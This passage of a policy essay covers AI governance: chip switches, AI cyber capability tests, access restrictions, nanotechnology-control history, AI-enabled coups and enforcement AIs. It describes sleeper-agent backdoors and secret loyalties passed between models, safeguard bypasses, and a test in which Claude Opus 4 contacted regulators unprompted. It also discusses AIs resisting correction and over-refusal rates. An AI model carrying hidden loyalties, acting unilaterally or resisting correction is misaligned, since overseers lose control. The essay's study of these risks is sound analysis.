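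The critic argued that international agreements are useful because they replace threats with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. Without procedures, every argument about safety could turn into something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear powers can use radar to see whether missiles are coming, but under Plan A, leaders might have to act on the advice of experts who disagreed.

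A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had discussed how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The member also thought that openness combined with the threat of destruction would be much better than the present situation, even if countries had to handle each dispute as it arose. That may be true, but it does not explain why two governments would put their economies at each other's mercy before agreeing on how to settle disputes.

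Smaller penalties might help, such as a tribunal ordering a country to switch off 1% of its chips for a month. But a government that could impose such penalties by itself would find them easy to use, and that ease made the selective switch so useful for extortion. The tribunal would have to be independent of both countries, and both would have to accept that it might rule against them.

### Cheaper cyberattacks

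Sabotage used to require a large and expensive organisation, but AI is changing this quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI systems can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences, without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

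AISI had spent five months preparing Zero Energy and had not planted any way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

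GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Breaking into an office network is also different from damaging machinery. Even so, Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

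Cheap attacks would make the threats behind MAIM easier to carry out but its balance less stable. If criminals could wreck a data centre too, the victim might retaliate against the wrong government. The country with the best AI could also use it to repair its own systems and break into everybody else's. It might become the hardest country to sabotage just as it came closest to dominating the others, in which case MAIM would hold back only its rivals.

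### Who can use the strongest models

Companies can reduce misuse by limiting who may use their best models and for what. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests where people tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account.

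Many attackers do not need the best models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed their lower cost largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix.

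Restricting the strongest models leaves ordinary criminals with weaker tools and a few companies and governments with much better ones. The companies can remove the safeguards for themselves, and governments can ask them to, as AISI's tests show. Restricting access is a reasonable way to gain time to repair software, but it does nothing to stop those companies and governments from using the models for attacks themselves.

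The American government has already used its power to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, and DW reports that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The government did not formally ban Americans from using the models, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to be sure of complying.

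Anthropic said the government imposed the controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to discover software flaws (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). By 27 June the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Three days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide but offered Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

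The order lasted 18 days and had a plausible safety reason, so it is not clear evidence of abuse. But the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Outsiders had no good way to tell whether that label had influenced the decision. The government also cut off users around the world by sending a letter to one company, without needing a switch in anyone's chips.

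### Testing a switch before a crisis

Engineers could test whether an all-or-nothing switch would shut down every country's chips by installing one in a few thousand chips in the United States and China. Each government could pay a team to try to keep its own chips running through a shutdown. If either team succeeded, the switch would be selective in practice, even if the treaty said otherwise. The teams would need several years and access to the chip factories, because a government that planned to cheat would have both.

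The two countries could then shut down every data centre for a planned hour. This would show roughly how much each depended on AI, and a service that kept running might reveal hidden chips. They would have to repeat the test regularly, since either economy could change. If one side's losses became much smaller than the other's, they could renegotiate before that side was tempted to make threats.

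MAIM is much harder to test, because secretly breaking into a rival's data centre for practice looks the same as preparing to attack it. Governments could learn something from exercises on their own equipment, but they wouldn't learn whether a rival would believe their warnings or retaliate.

Powers like the one the Commerce Department used in June will leave a record that people can examine. A law could require the government to publish its reasons within a month and show the evidence to a court. If judges and outside experts repeatedly found that the orders addressed real dangers, the public would have some reason to trust that the government was using the power as intended. If the government stopped a company mainly for criticising the president, the public would have a strong reason to take the power away.

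## Molecular manufacturing and the fear of a single controller

Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products molecule by molecule. Between 1986 and about 2008, a small group of engineers and writers debated how to keep it from putting one government in charge of the world. They considered a worldwide ban, a cautious leader that would stay ahead of everyone else, and factories that would work only with permission from a central office. Such factories would have been much like AI chips with remote off switches, except that they could also copy themselves.

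The argument began when Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, described assemblers, microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He later decided that free-moving assemblers were needlessly complicated, and *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) instead describes nanofactories that could sit on a desk. Fixed machinery inside a nanofactory would join molecules into tiny blocks, larger machinery would join those into bigger blocks, and so on up to a finished laptop or solar panel. Drexler estimated that a 10-kilogram nanofactory could make 10 kilograms of products, such as another nanofactory, in hours or less.

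### A ten-day lead

Suppose a country builds a factory that copies itself every day, and every copy does the same. The country would have 2 factories after one day, 1,024 after ten days, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. If a second country started ten days later with the same design, it would have about a thousandth as many factories for as long as both kept doubling.

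In general, if a factory takes time *T* to copy itself, a lead of *L* multiplies the leader's advantage by 2^(*L*/*T*). The lead that matters therefore depends entirely on how fast the factories copy themselves:

| Time to make a copy | Lead that gives a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 10 days |
| 1 year | 10 years |

Real factories would run short of materials. A billion 10-kilogram factories would weigh about 10 million tonnes, and half of them would have to be built on the last day. Building that half would take about 5 million tonnes of material, roughly the weight of steel the world makes in a day, so mines and power stations would have to multiply too. If neither country could run more than a billion factories, the leader would reach the limit on day 30 and would have ten days to decide whether to let the follower catch up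 on day 40.

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, thought molecular manufacturing would make an armed peace between equals very unstable. He suggested that the first stage of production might double every 15 minutes or so, and each doubling a country missed would leave it with about half its rival's forces. A government that suspected its rival had begun to rearm would risk falling far behind if it waited for proof.

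It might also have to attack first. Gubrud expected both sides to fill the oceans and nearby space with small weapons, all mixed together. An attacker could order its weapons to strike everywhere at the same moment. As the weapons became more crowded, even a warning sent at the speed of light would reach the victim's forces too late.

Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a lead large enough to rule the others, because research was spread across the world, nuclear weapons would remain a deterrent for a long time, and democratic politicians might not have the nerve to attack. But he thought the fear of falling behind would start an arms race. If a country did get far ahead, it would have at most a few years to choose between imposing a world order and facing a rival with the same technology.

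He concluded that the world would eventually need "a single global regime" for security, which nations would build by agreement while keeping their local laws. He recognised that a world government might become a tyranny, but he said little about how the nations could stop it once they had given up their separate armies.

### Drexler's leading force

Drexler feared tyranny as much as war. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city, but they cannot occupy it or make people obey. He thought an aggressive state could use replicators (machines that copy themselves) and AI to seize territory and control the people in it, even "a nation of Gandhis". Governments have always needed people to work and fight for them, but *Engines of Creation* warns that totalitarian states "needing neither workers nor soldiers might well discard most of the population."

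He considered the obvious ways to prevent this and rejected nearly all of them. A worldwide ban would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each useful. Inspectors could not reliably find microscopic machines or software. A single power could try to enforce a ban by conquest, but it would have to occupy countries with nuclear weapons. Everyone would then have to trust the conqueror to stop its own research and keep watch over the world forever.

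He did not expect a balance of power to last, because "a lag of a single day could be fatal". The democracies and the Soviet Union could develop the technology together, but he compared the result to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn. They would be equally strong, and each would be safer if he shot first.

Drexler answered that the democracies should develop assemblers first and proceed carefully. The leading force, his term for whoever was ahead, would need a comfortable lead, since people who think they are losing a race may panic. It could gain time by destroying the records of how it made the first assemblers. Other researchers could use sealed laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone broke in. Each would have a workspace no wider than a human hair, and researchers could take out designs but not machines.

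He admitted that this would create "a concentration of power greater than any in history". To control it, he wanted checks and balances, public scrutiny, and institutions whose aims would be so hard to change that even the Soviet Union might have some confidence in them. He pointed out that democratic governments can already imprison and kill their citizens, and people live with this because those governments are fairly restrained.

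That is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks great power always leads to tyranny, but it is hard to reconcile with his own warning about states that need neither workers nor soldiers. Democratic governments may be restrained partly because they depend on the people they govern, and his leading force would have the machines that end this dependence.

### Active shields

The leading force would use its time to build active shields, automated defences that protect people without threatening anyone. Drexler modelled them on the immune system. Small machines would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would test the designs in sealed laboratories by inventing new threats and seeing whether the shields survived.

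He thought defenders would have large advantages, including prepared positions, local knowledge and plentiful resources, and might also have much better technology. If automated engineering systems worked a million times as fast as human engineers, they would put a million years of engineering into the shields in one year.

Drexler wanted to separate defence from attack as far as possible. His example was a system in space that would shoot down missiles only when thousands took off at once. It would be unable to tell which country had fired them, and no general could give it daily orders, so it would get in the way of any attacker, including the country that built it. Vitalik Buterin's proposal for pausing all AI chips at once relies on much the same idea, since nobody could exempt their own side.

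A dangerous replicator, however, is much harder to define than a missile. Attackers would keep designing new replicators, so somebody would have to keep updating what the shield targets. A government with that power could make the shield treat a rebellious province's crops as a threat.

The shields would also depend on the leading force first stopping its rivals. Drexler admitted that nobody could predict who would win an open arms race between countries with assemblers. He expected the leading force to use its temporary military advantage to keep opponents from catching up, so the shields would face only attackers who had gathered their resources in secret. He hoped the leading force could do this without threatening any government's control of its own territory, but a government that learned it would never be allowed to catch up would probably feel threatened. Some people want shields so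 that nobody has to dominate the world, but this version begins with one side in a position to do so.

### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the dispute to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that a shield strong enough to protect all life on Earth would itself be extremely dangerous. Immune systems sometimes attack the bodies they protect, and he thought nothing could prevent a shield from attacking the biosphere in the same way. More generally, he expected the side effects of developing such defences to be "at least as dangerous" as the threats.

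Joy worried about an accident, not about a ruler misusing the shield. The two dangers call for different precautions. Engineers could reduce the risk of accidents by letting an operator switch off or correct the shield, but the operator could then use those controls to coerce people.

Joy preferred relinquishment, meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally, partly because other countries and terrorists could easily copy them, and that treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. But this was a poor precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

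Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. Companies would do most of the research, often using the same tools for harmless and dangerous purposes, so inspectors would have to check it on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

Drexler had already argued against this proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He wrote that only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely, and that if anything like a modern government were in charge, this policing would be about as dangerous as the technology it was meant to stop. Joy's defenders could reply that a long delay would still be useful, but police would have to watch everyone more closely the longer the delay had to last and the smaller laboratories became.

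### Whether a ban could work

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, describes how Joy's essay alarmed campaign groups, including ETC, which called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Others turned to arms control. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* argued that non-proliferation institutions should address the new weapons before anyone could build them.

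In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas argued that a total ban would make the world more dangerous. He argued that responsible groups would be the first to obey, so the people developing defences would stop work while criminals and hostile governments continued.

He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that several decades later German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example proves little, because the German army paid for those missiles and the British ban on private experiments did not stop the British government from developing its own.

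Freitas's own proposal is better than the story. He would ban only the most dangerous machines, such as replicators that could find their own raw materials and multiply in the wild, and regulate the rest according to risk. Governments already do this with things that burn or explode. Anyone can buy a highway flare, a large firework may require a licence, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons to a few countries.

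A narrow ban would leave most people alone, but governments would still have to find anyone who broke it. Freitas wanted more monitoring, as well as defences prepared in advance. He also wanted to speed up responsible groups and slow down the others, which requires someone to decide which groups are responsible. By late 2003 Joy had come to a similar view. Freitas reports that Joy said the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should "give the good guys a head start". Drexler had proposed a head start for the democracies 17 years earlier.

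### A factory that asks permission

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), proposed a more detailed plan in which a single international programme would develop the technology before several countries began to race. The nanofactories it produced would be widely available but would make only approved products. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes an earlier form of this idea, in which regulators would inspect experimental devices and ordinary people could make as many of the approved ones as they liked.

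In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder imagined a nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. To make a bicycle, a user would choose a design from a central library, and the nanofactory would request permission from a central controller. The nanofactory would check that the design carried the library's cryptographic signature and that the bicycle was legal where the user lived, then build it. It would make certain medical tools only if a doctor requested them.

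If a user unplugged the factory from the network, it could permanently disable itself. If she tried to open it, it would report her, and the police would arrest her. The controller could also disable every factory of the same model if someone discovered a security flaw. Phoenix and Treder suggested that the factories, and even the products, might contain tracking devices.

Phoenix and Treder wanted to leave inventors as free as possible. A designer could work with ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each, some of which might contain a motor or a computer. The blocks would be small enough to make almost anything but too large to handle single molecules, so nobody could use them to build a new, unrestricted nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely invent robots this way.

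The scheme's best feature is that it gives people fewer reasons to rebel against it. Phoenix and Treder expected that once the first nanofactory existed, a second independent project would be easier and more dangerous. Fewer people would want to start one if everyone already had cheap goods. A government that kept the technology to itself would create a black market and then need more police to suppress it.

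But the controller would know where every factory was and what it had made. If dockworkers went on strike in a country that made its medicines, clothes and spare parts in nanofactories, the controller could refuse to make anything for them except bread and call this a security measure. According to Treder, CRN wanted to stop any single country, alliance or company from monopolising the technology. An international controller would avoid that kind of monopoly but would itself be a monopoly.

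Phoenix and Treder knew that molecular manufacturing could help tyrants. Their *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers, alongside a fast arms race and economic disruption. In *A Time to Prepare*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2005, Treder estimated that for about a million dollars, nanofactories could make enough networked cameras for governments to "watch our every move." That is less than a fiftieth of a cent per person, though governments would also have to pay for people and computers to monitor the footage. Treder also warned that attempts to control the technology might lead to abusive restrictions.

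In *The Need for Limits*, Phoenix thought that molecular manufacturing could let people escape many of today's limits, including laws, and that this might end in a dictatorship over the whole planet. He thought the biggest problem of all might be designing a system of near-absolute power that would not become corrupt. CRN's nanofactory does not solve this problem, because cryptography can give the controller command of a factory but cannot make the controller answer to the public.

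### One stolen factory

The controller would also have to be almost perfect at its job. If somebody removed the restrictions from one nanofactory, and it and every copy duplicated themselves hourly, there could be nearly 17 million (2²⁴) unrestricted factories a day later, given enough raw material.

Even extremely good controls might fail. If people had a billion nanofactories, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of being hacked, the chance that at least one would be hacked within a year would be about 63%. Phoenix and Treder thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable" with methods from smart cards, mobile phones and systems that stop people from copying films, although hackers had already broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999.

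Controls on AI chips can tolerate some theft because a stolen chip, unlike a stolen nanofactory, cannot make copies of itself. The AI Futures Project's Plan A can tolerate 1.5% of the world's chips being missing, but controls on nanofactories might fail if a single machine were lost. Whoever enforced those controls would have a good excuse to search every house and read every engineer's messages.

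AI models are more like nanofactories, since a thief can copy a stolen model in minutes. But each copy needs chips to run on, so governments can limit the damage by watching large data centres.

### Machines that stop when the instructions stop

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a different safeguard, called the broadcast architecture. A separate computer would broadcast each step of construction, and all the machines in range would carry it out. The machines would not store the instructions themselves, so they would stop if the broadcast stopped, and a machine that escaped from the building would be useless.

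Freitas suggests combining this with a "vitamin architecture", in which the machines also need an ingredient that they cannot make or find in nature. A runaway machine would then need both a signal and the ingredient to reproduce. It also could not evolve, because it would carry no instructions that could mutate.

Controlling the machines by transmitter is very good protection against accidents, and it does not require a world government. A hospital could use its own transmitter to order its machines to make medicines. If the machines malfunctioned, a technician could turn the transmitter off.

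The safety device would not stop the hospital's director from ordering the machines to make weapons. To prevent that, someone outside the hospital would have to approve the instructions, which would turn the device into a means of control. Whoever sent the broadcasts could decide what each town made, or halt production there until its mayor resigned.

The design would determine how selective that power was. If one transmitter sent identical instructions to every machine in the world, its operator could not cut off a single town without stopping everyone else's machines. Phoenix and Treder's nanofactories would each have a separate connection, so their controller could cut off one household. The supplier of the "vitamin" could do the same by refusing to sell to certain customers. Engineers can therefore make machines safe from accidents without giving anyone much new power over people, but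 preventing deliberate misuse is much harder without a controller.

### The technology in 2026

Nobody had built a nanofactory by December 2026, and researchers still disagreed about whether anyone could. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. Drexler replied that Smalley had refuted only the science-fiction version. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the technical case. Drexler reports that the committee found that people could calculate how such systems would perform in theory but could not confidently predict their actual performance, and that it called for experiments.

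"Atomically precise manufacturing" is a newer name for roughly the same thing as molecular manufacturing, according to notes of a conversation with Drexler that Open Philanthropy (2015) published. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found little academic work on the subject. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible.

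Some steps towards molecular manufacturing have become easier, though none of this amounts to a factory that can copy itself. Researchers can fold DNA into precise shapes, move single atoms with special microscopes, and use AI to design new proteins, which Drexler expected to serve as early construction machinery.

The slow progress helps explain why the idea moved into discussions of AI. Perhaps an AGI could design the machines that people could not. Drexler had already imagined a leading force whose automated engineers did a million years of work in one, gaining it an overwhelming advantage that it used to give everyone permanent protection. A pivotal act is much the same plan with less time for caution. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008) appeared as a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used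 microscopic machines in his example of an AGI that melts the world's GPUs.

Such a plan needs two inventions that do not yet exist, AGI and molecular manufacturing, and the AGI would have to develop the second quickly. That makes the plan less likely to work, but it offers little reassurance to people who fear domination, because an AGI that could not build microscopic machines might still find other ways to stop its rivals, and its owners could misuse those too.

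### Which fears depended on nanotechnology

Some of the dangers in this debate required molecular machines, or at least something alive, because an ordinary factory cannot escape into the wild and build copies of itself from what it finds there. A treaty on AI chips therefore has no close equivalent to Drexler's replicators or to the shield that Joy feared would attack the biosphere, though engineered viruses are much closer.

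The importance of a ten-day lead also depended on very fast copying. Gubrud pointed out that a fully automated industry could copy itself even without nanotechnology, though probably much more slowly. Suppose AI and robots could double a country's factories every year. A ten-day lead would then give it only about 2% more factories than its rival (2^(10/365) ≈ 1.02), and a six-month lead would give it 41% more. A country with a lead like that might still win if its AI designed far better weapons, but starting a little earlier would not be enough by itself.

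Most of the political fears applied to any machines that could do nearly every kind of work. A government with obedient robots of any size might stop needing its citizens, and it could produce cameras and weapons cheaply in any automated factory. Gubrud expected AI alone to create a war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance". People who relied on AI for their work would also face the problem CRN had described, because they would be as vulnerable to whoever could switch it off as nanofactory owners would have been to the central controller.

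Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has since revisited his shields in *Defend Against Physical Threats*, under the heading "Multipolar Active Shields". "Multipolar" means many powers would share the defence, whereas his original plan depended on one leading force. Slower factories would make sharing easier. A country that wanted to overwhelm the others with robots would have to open mines and build power stations where satellites could see them. Its rivals would then have months or years to object, negotiate or build their own.

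## Enforcement carried out by AI instead of people

If AI systems and robots did the work of inspectors and police, a government could supervise many more AI projects with far fewer staff. But it would lose the employees who might refuse to carry out an unjust order.

### When soldiers refuse

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they opposed. They held him at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, defied them from its parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside to protect him. The plotters wanted Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, to storm the building on the second night. Alpha's officers expected a massacre and refused, and the coup collapsed the next day.

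People do not reliably refuse orders. Seven months earlier, the same unit had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians. By August its officers had reason to fear that politicians would blame them for another massacre.

The more people a ruler needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a coup depends on 20 commanders, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the ruler replaced them with 20 copies of one AI system that also has a 10% chance of refusing, the copies would probably all make the same decision, so the chance of any refusal would be only about 10%. The ruler could also test the order on a private copy and reword it until the AI obeyed, whereas a general he tested this way might report him.

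### How AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI better than the best human experts at weapons design, cyberattack and political strategy could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. The dangers it describes would be especially serious in an agency that polices AI projects.

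Military AI could end up loyal to a head of state, as in Hadshar's coup scenario, even if its developers also trained it to obey the law. If they did not make clear whether loyalty or the law takes priority, it might carry out some of the leader's illegal orders.

The law creating an AI inspectorate might let the inspectorate's director close any data centre that posed an "imminent danger" and also decide which ones did. If the director declared an opposition newspaper's servers dangerous, an AI trained to follow both the law and the director would have little reason to refuse to shut them down.

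A secret loyalty of the kind Hadshar describes could also pass from one AI to the next. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated part of this on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

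An inspectorate's AI would be a good place to plant a hidden loyalty, because the inspectorate would probably have to buy it from one of the companies it inspected. That company could make the AI overlook the company's own secret project and report everyone else's. If the inspectorate also used this AI to check the army's AI for hidden loyalties, one compromised system could approve another.

The last danger *AI-Enabled Coups* describes is that a few people might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or take control of military robots. They would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

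Forethought recommends sharing the strongest AI among several independent groups. That is hard to combine with an inspectorate whose job is to keep dangerous AI from spreading. The inspectorate could also end up with exclusive access to the strongest AI just by doing its job well. It would have a good argument for keeping that AI to itself, since a weaker one might not catch a leading laboratory that was cheating.

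Some of the other safeguards would suit an inspectorate better. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outsiders to audit AI models and their training data and code, and they want security that even senior executives cannot bypass. They think governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An inspectorate could similarly have two companies' systems examine the same evidence, and close a data centre only if both systems recommended it and a judge approved.

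They also advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The founders of a worldwide inspectorate could easily claim that exception.

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But one person could not remove all of them, and some leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. This is a good reason to adopt the safeguards early. Early safeguards would do more to stop a director who gradually became tempted than one who had planned a coup from the start.

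### Arming democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI would free autocracies from their dependence on people who might refuse orders. He still wants democracies to have powerful military AI, because he sees no other way for them to resist autocracies, above all China. He hopes a coalition of democracies will become strong enough to contain autocracies and limit how they use AI against their own people.

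Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system that might turn on the body. Bill Joy made a similar comparison when he criticised Drexler's shields. Amodei would therefore arm democracies only "within limits". He considers it entirely illegitimate for a government to use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens or for mass propaganda. He treats fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists as harder cases, because democracies could also use them to defend themselves. His main fear is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that courts or legislatures might need to oversee such systems directly.

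Amodei does not think existing law is enough. The American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate how loyal each citizen was. He would support new legislation against this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

Amodei includes AI companies among the possible abusers, though he ranks them below governments. He also has a commercial interest in the policy, since Anthropic sells AI to the American government and competes with the Chinese companies he wants to deny chips.

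Amodei's limits would do less to restrain a body that policed AI worldwide, because most of the people it watched would be foreigners, and a ban on *domestic* surveillance would not protect them. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI. But if his coalition became as dominant as he hopes, the taboo would depend largely on its members' willingness to restrain themselves.

### Whether an enforcer should be able to refuse

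An AI that always obeys will serve whoever commands it, including someone who has stolen the director's password. An AI that can refuse might block a bad order, but its developers will have made some mistakes about what it should refuse, and it might resist when they try to correct those mistakes. A compromise is to let the AI refuse to act but require it to accept being shut down or retrained.

| Design | The director orders an illegal raid | Engineers find a fault and try to fix it |
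|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | The raid goes ahead | They succeed |
| Acts on its own judgement | The AI refuses | The AI may resist |
| Can refuse but accepts shutdown | The AI refuses, and the director may replace it | They succeed |

Microsoft put human control first in a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping AI under human control. According to THE Journal, the models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Accepting shutdown protects people from a malfunctioning AI, but not from a director who likes what the AI is doing.

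Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It also tells Claude not to resist legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but a government would probably want a specialised model for enforcement, and Anthropic has said that some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

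A ruler can get around this compromise by replacing whoever refuses. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and his army took part in the killings in June. Replacing an AI might take only minutes if the director had an obedient one ready. Refusal is a much stronger check if the director needs other people's permission to install a new model.

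*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law for the people they serve, especially in government. Laws are public and courts can settle disagreements about them, so citizens would not have to rely on a company's idea of ethics. But some harmful orders are legal. In another scenario from Forethought, a company trains its engineering AI to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. The AI could then help them put secret loyalties into the next model. A president with a majority in parliament could also legalize a harmful order before giving it.

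An AI that refused orders too readily would cause different problems. Suppose an inspectorate's AI receives 10,000 orders a year, 10 of them abusive, and refuses 99% of the abusive orders and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would refuse about 10 abusive orders and 100 legitimate ones, so about ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes. The inspectorate's director would have a good case for demanding an override, and could later use it to force through an abusive order.

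Each of the AI's refusals could go to a court that the director did not control, so that neither the AI nor the director would have the final word. That would mean about two cases a week, which a few judges could handle. In an emergency the inspectorate might need to act before a judge could read the file, so the law could let it pause a data centre for a day but not raid the building or arrest anyone.

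### How models have behaved in tests

Some experiments suggest that AI might refuse unethical instructions too rarely. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which people could earn more money by lying about dice rolls. Participants could delegate the reporting to another person or to a language model. When told to cheat as much as possible, the language models complied far more often than the human helpers did. Newer models may behave differently, and lying about dice is very different from helping with a coup. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI will refuse as often as an ordinary employee would.

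An AI may also do more than refuse. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to email, evidence that a drug company had falsified trial results, and instructions to act boldly. The model wrote to regulators and a news organisation without asking anyone. Many people would admire an employee who did that, but if an enforcement AI behaved the same way, a criminal or a foreign government could use forged evidence to make it act against an honest director.

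### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The company that supplies an AI can also limit its use by contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later disagreed about what the military could do with Claude.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

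The wording mattered because Anthropic's terms would not let the government use Claude to analyse recordings of every conversation in public places. "Any lawful use" would allow it, if Amodei is right that the government could legally make those recordings.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The department's contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work either.

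Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on 27 August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The judge considered it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

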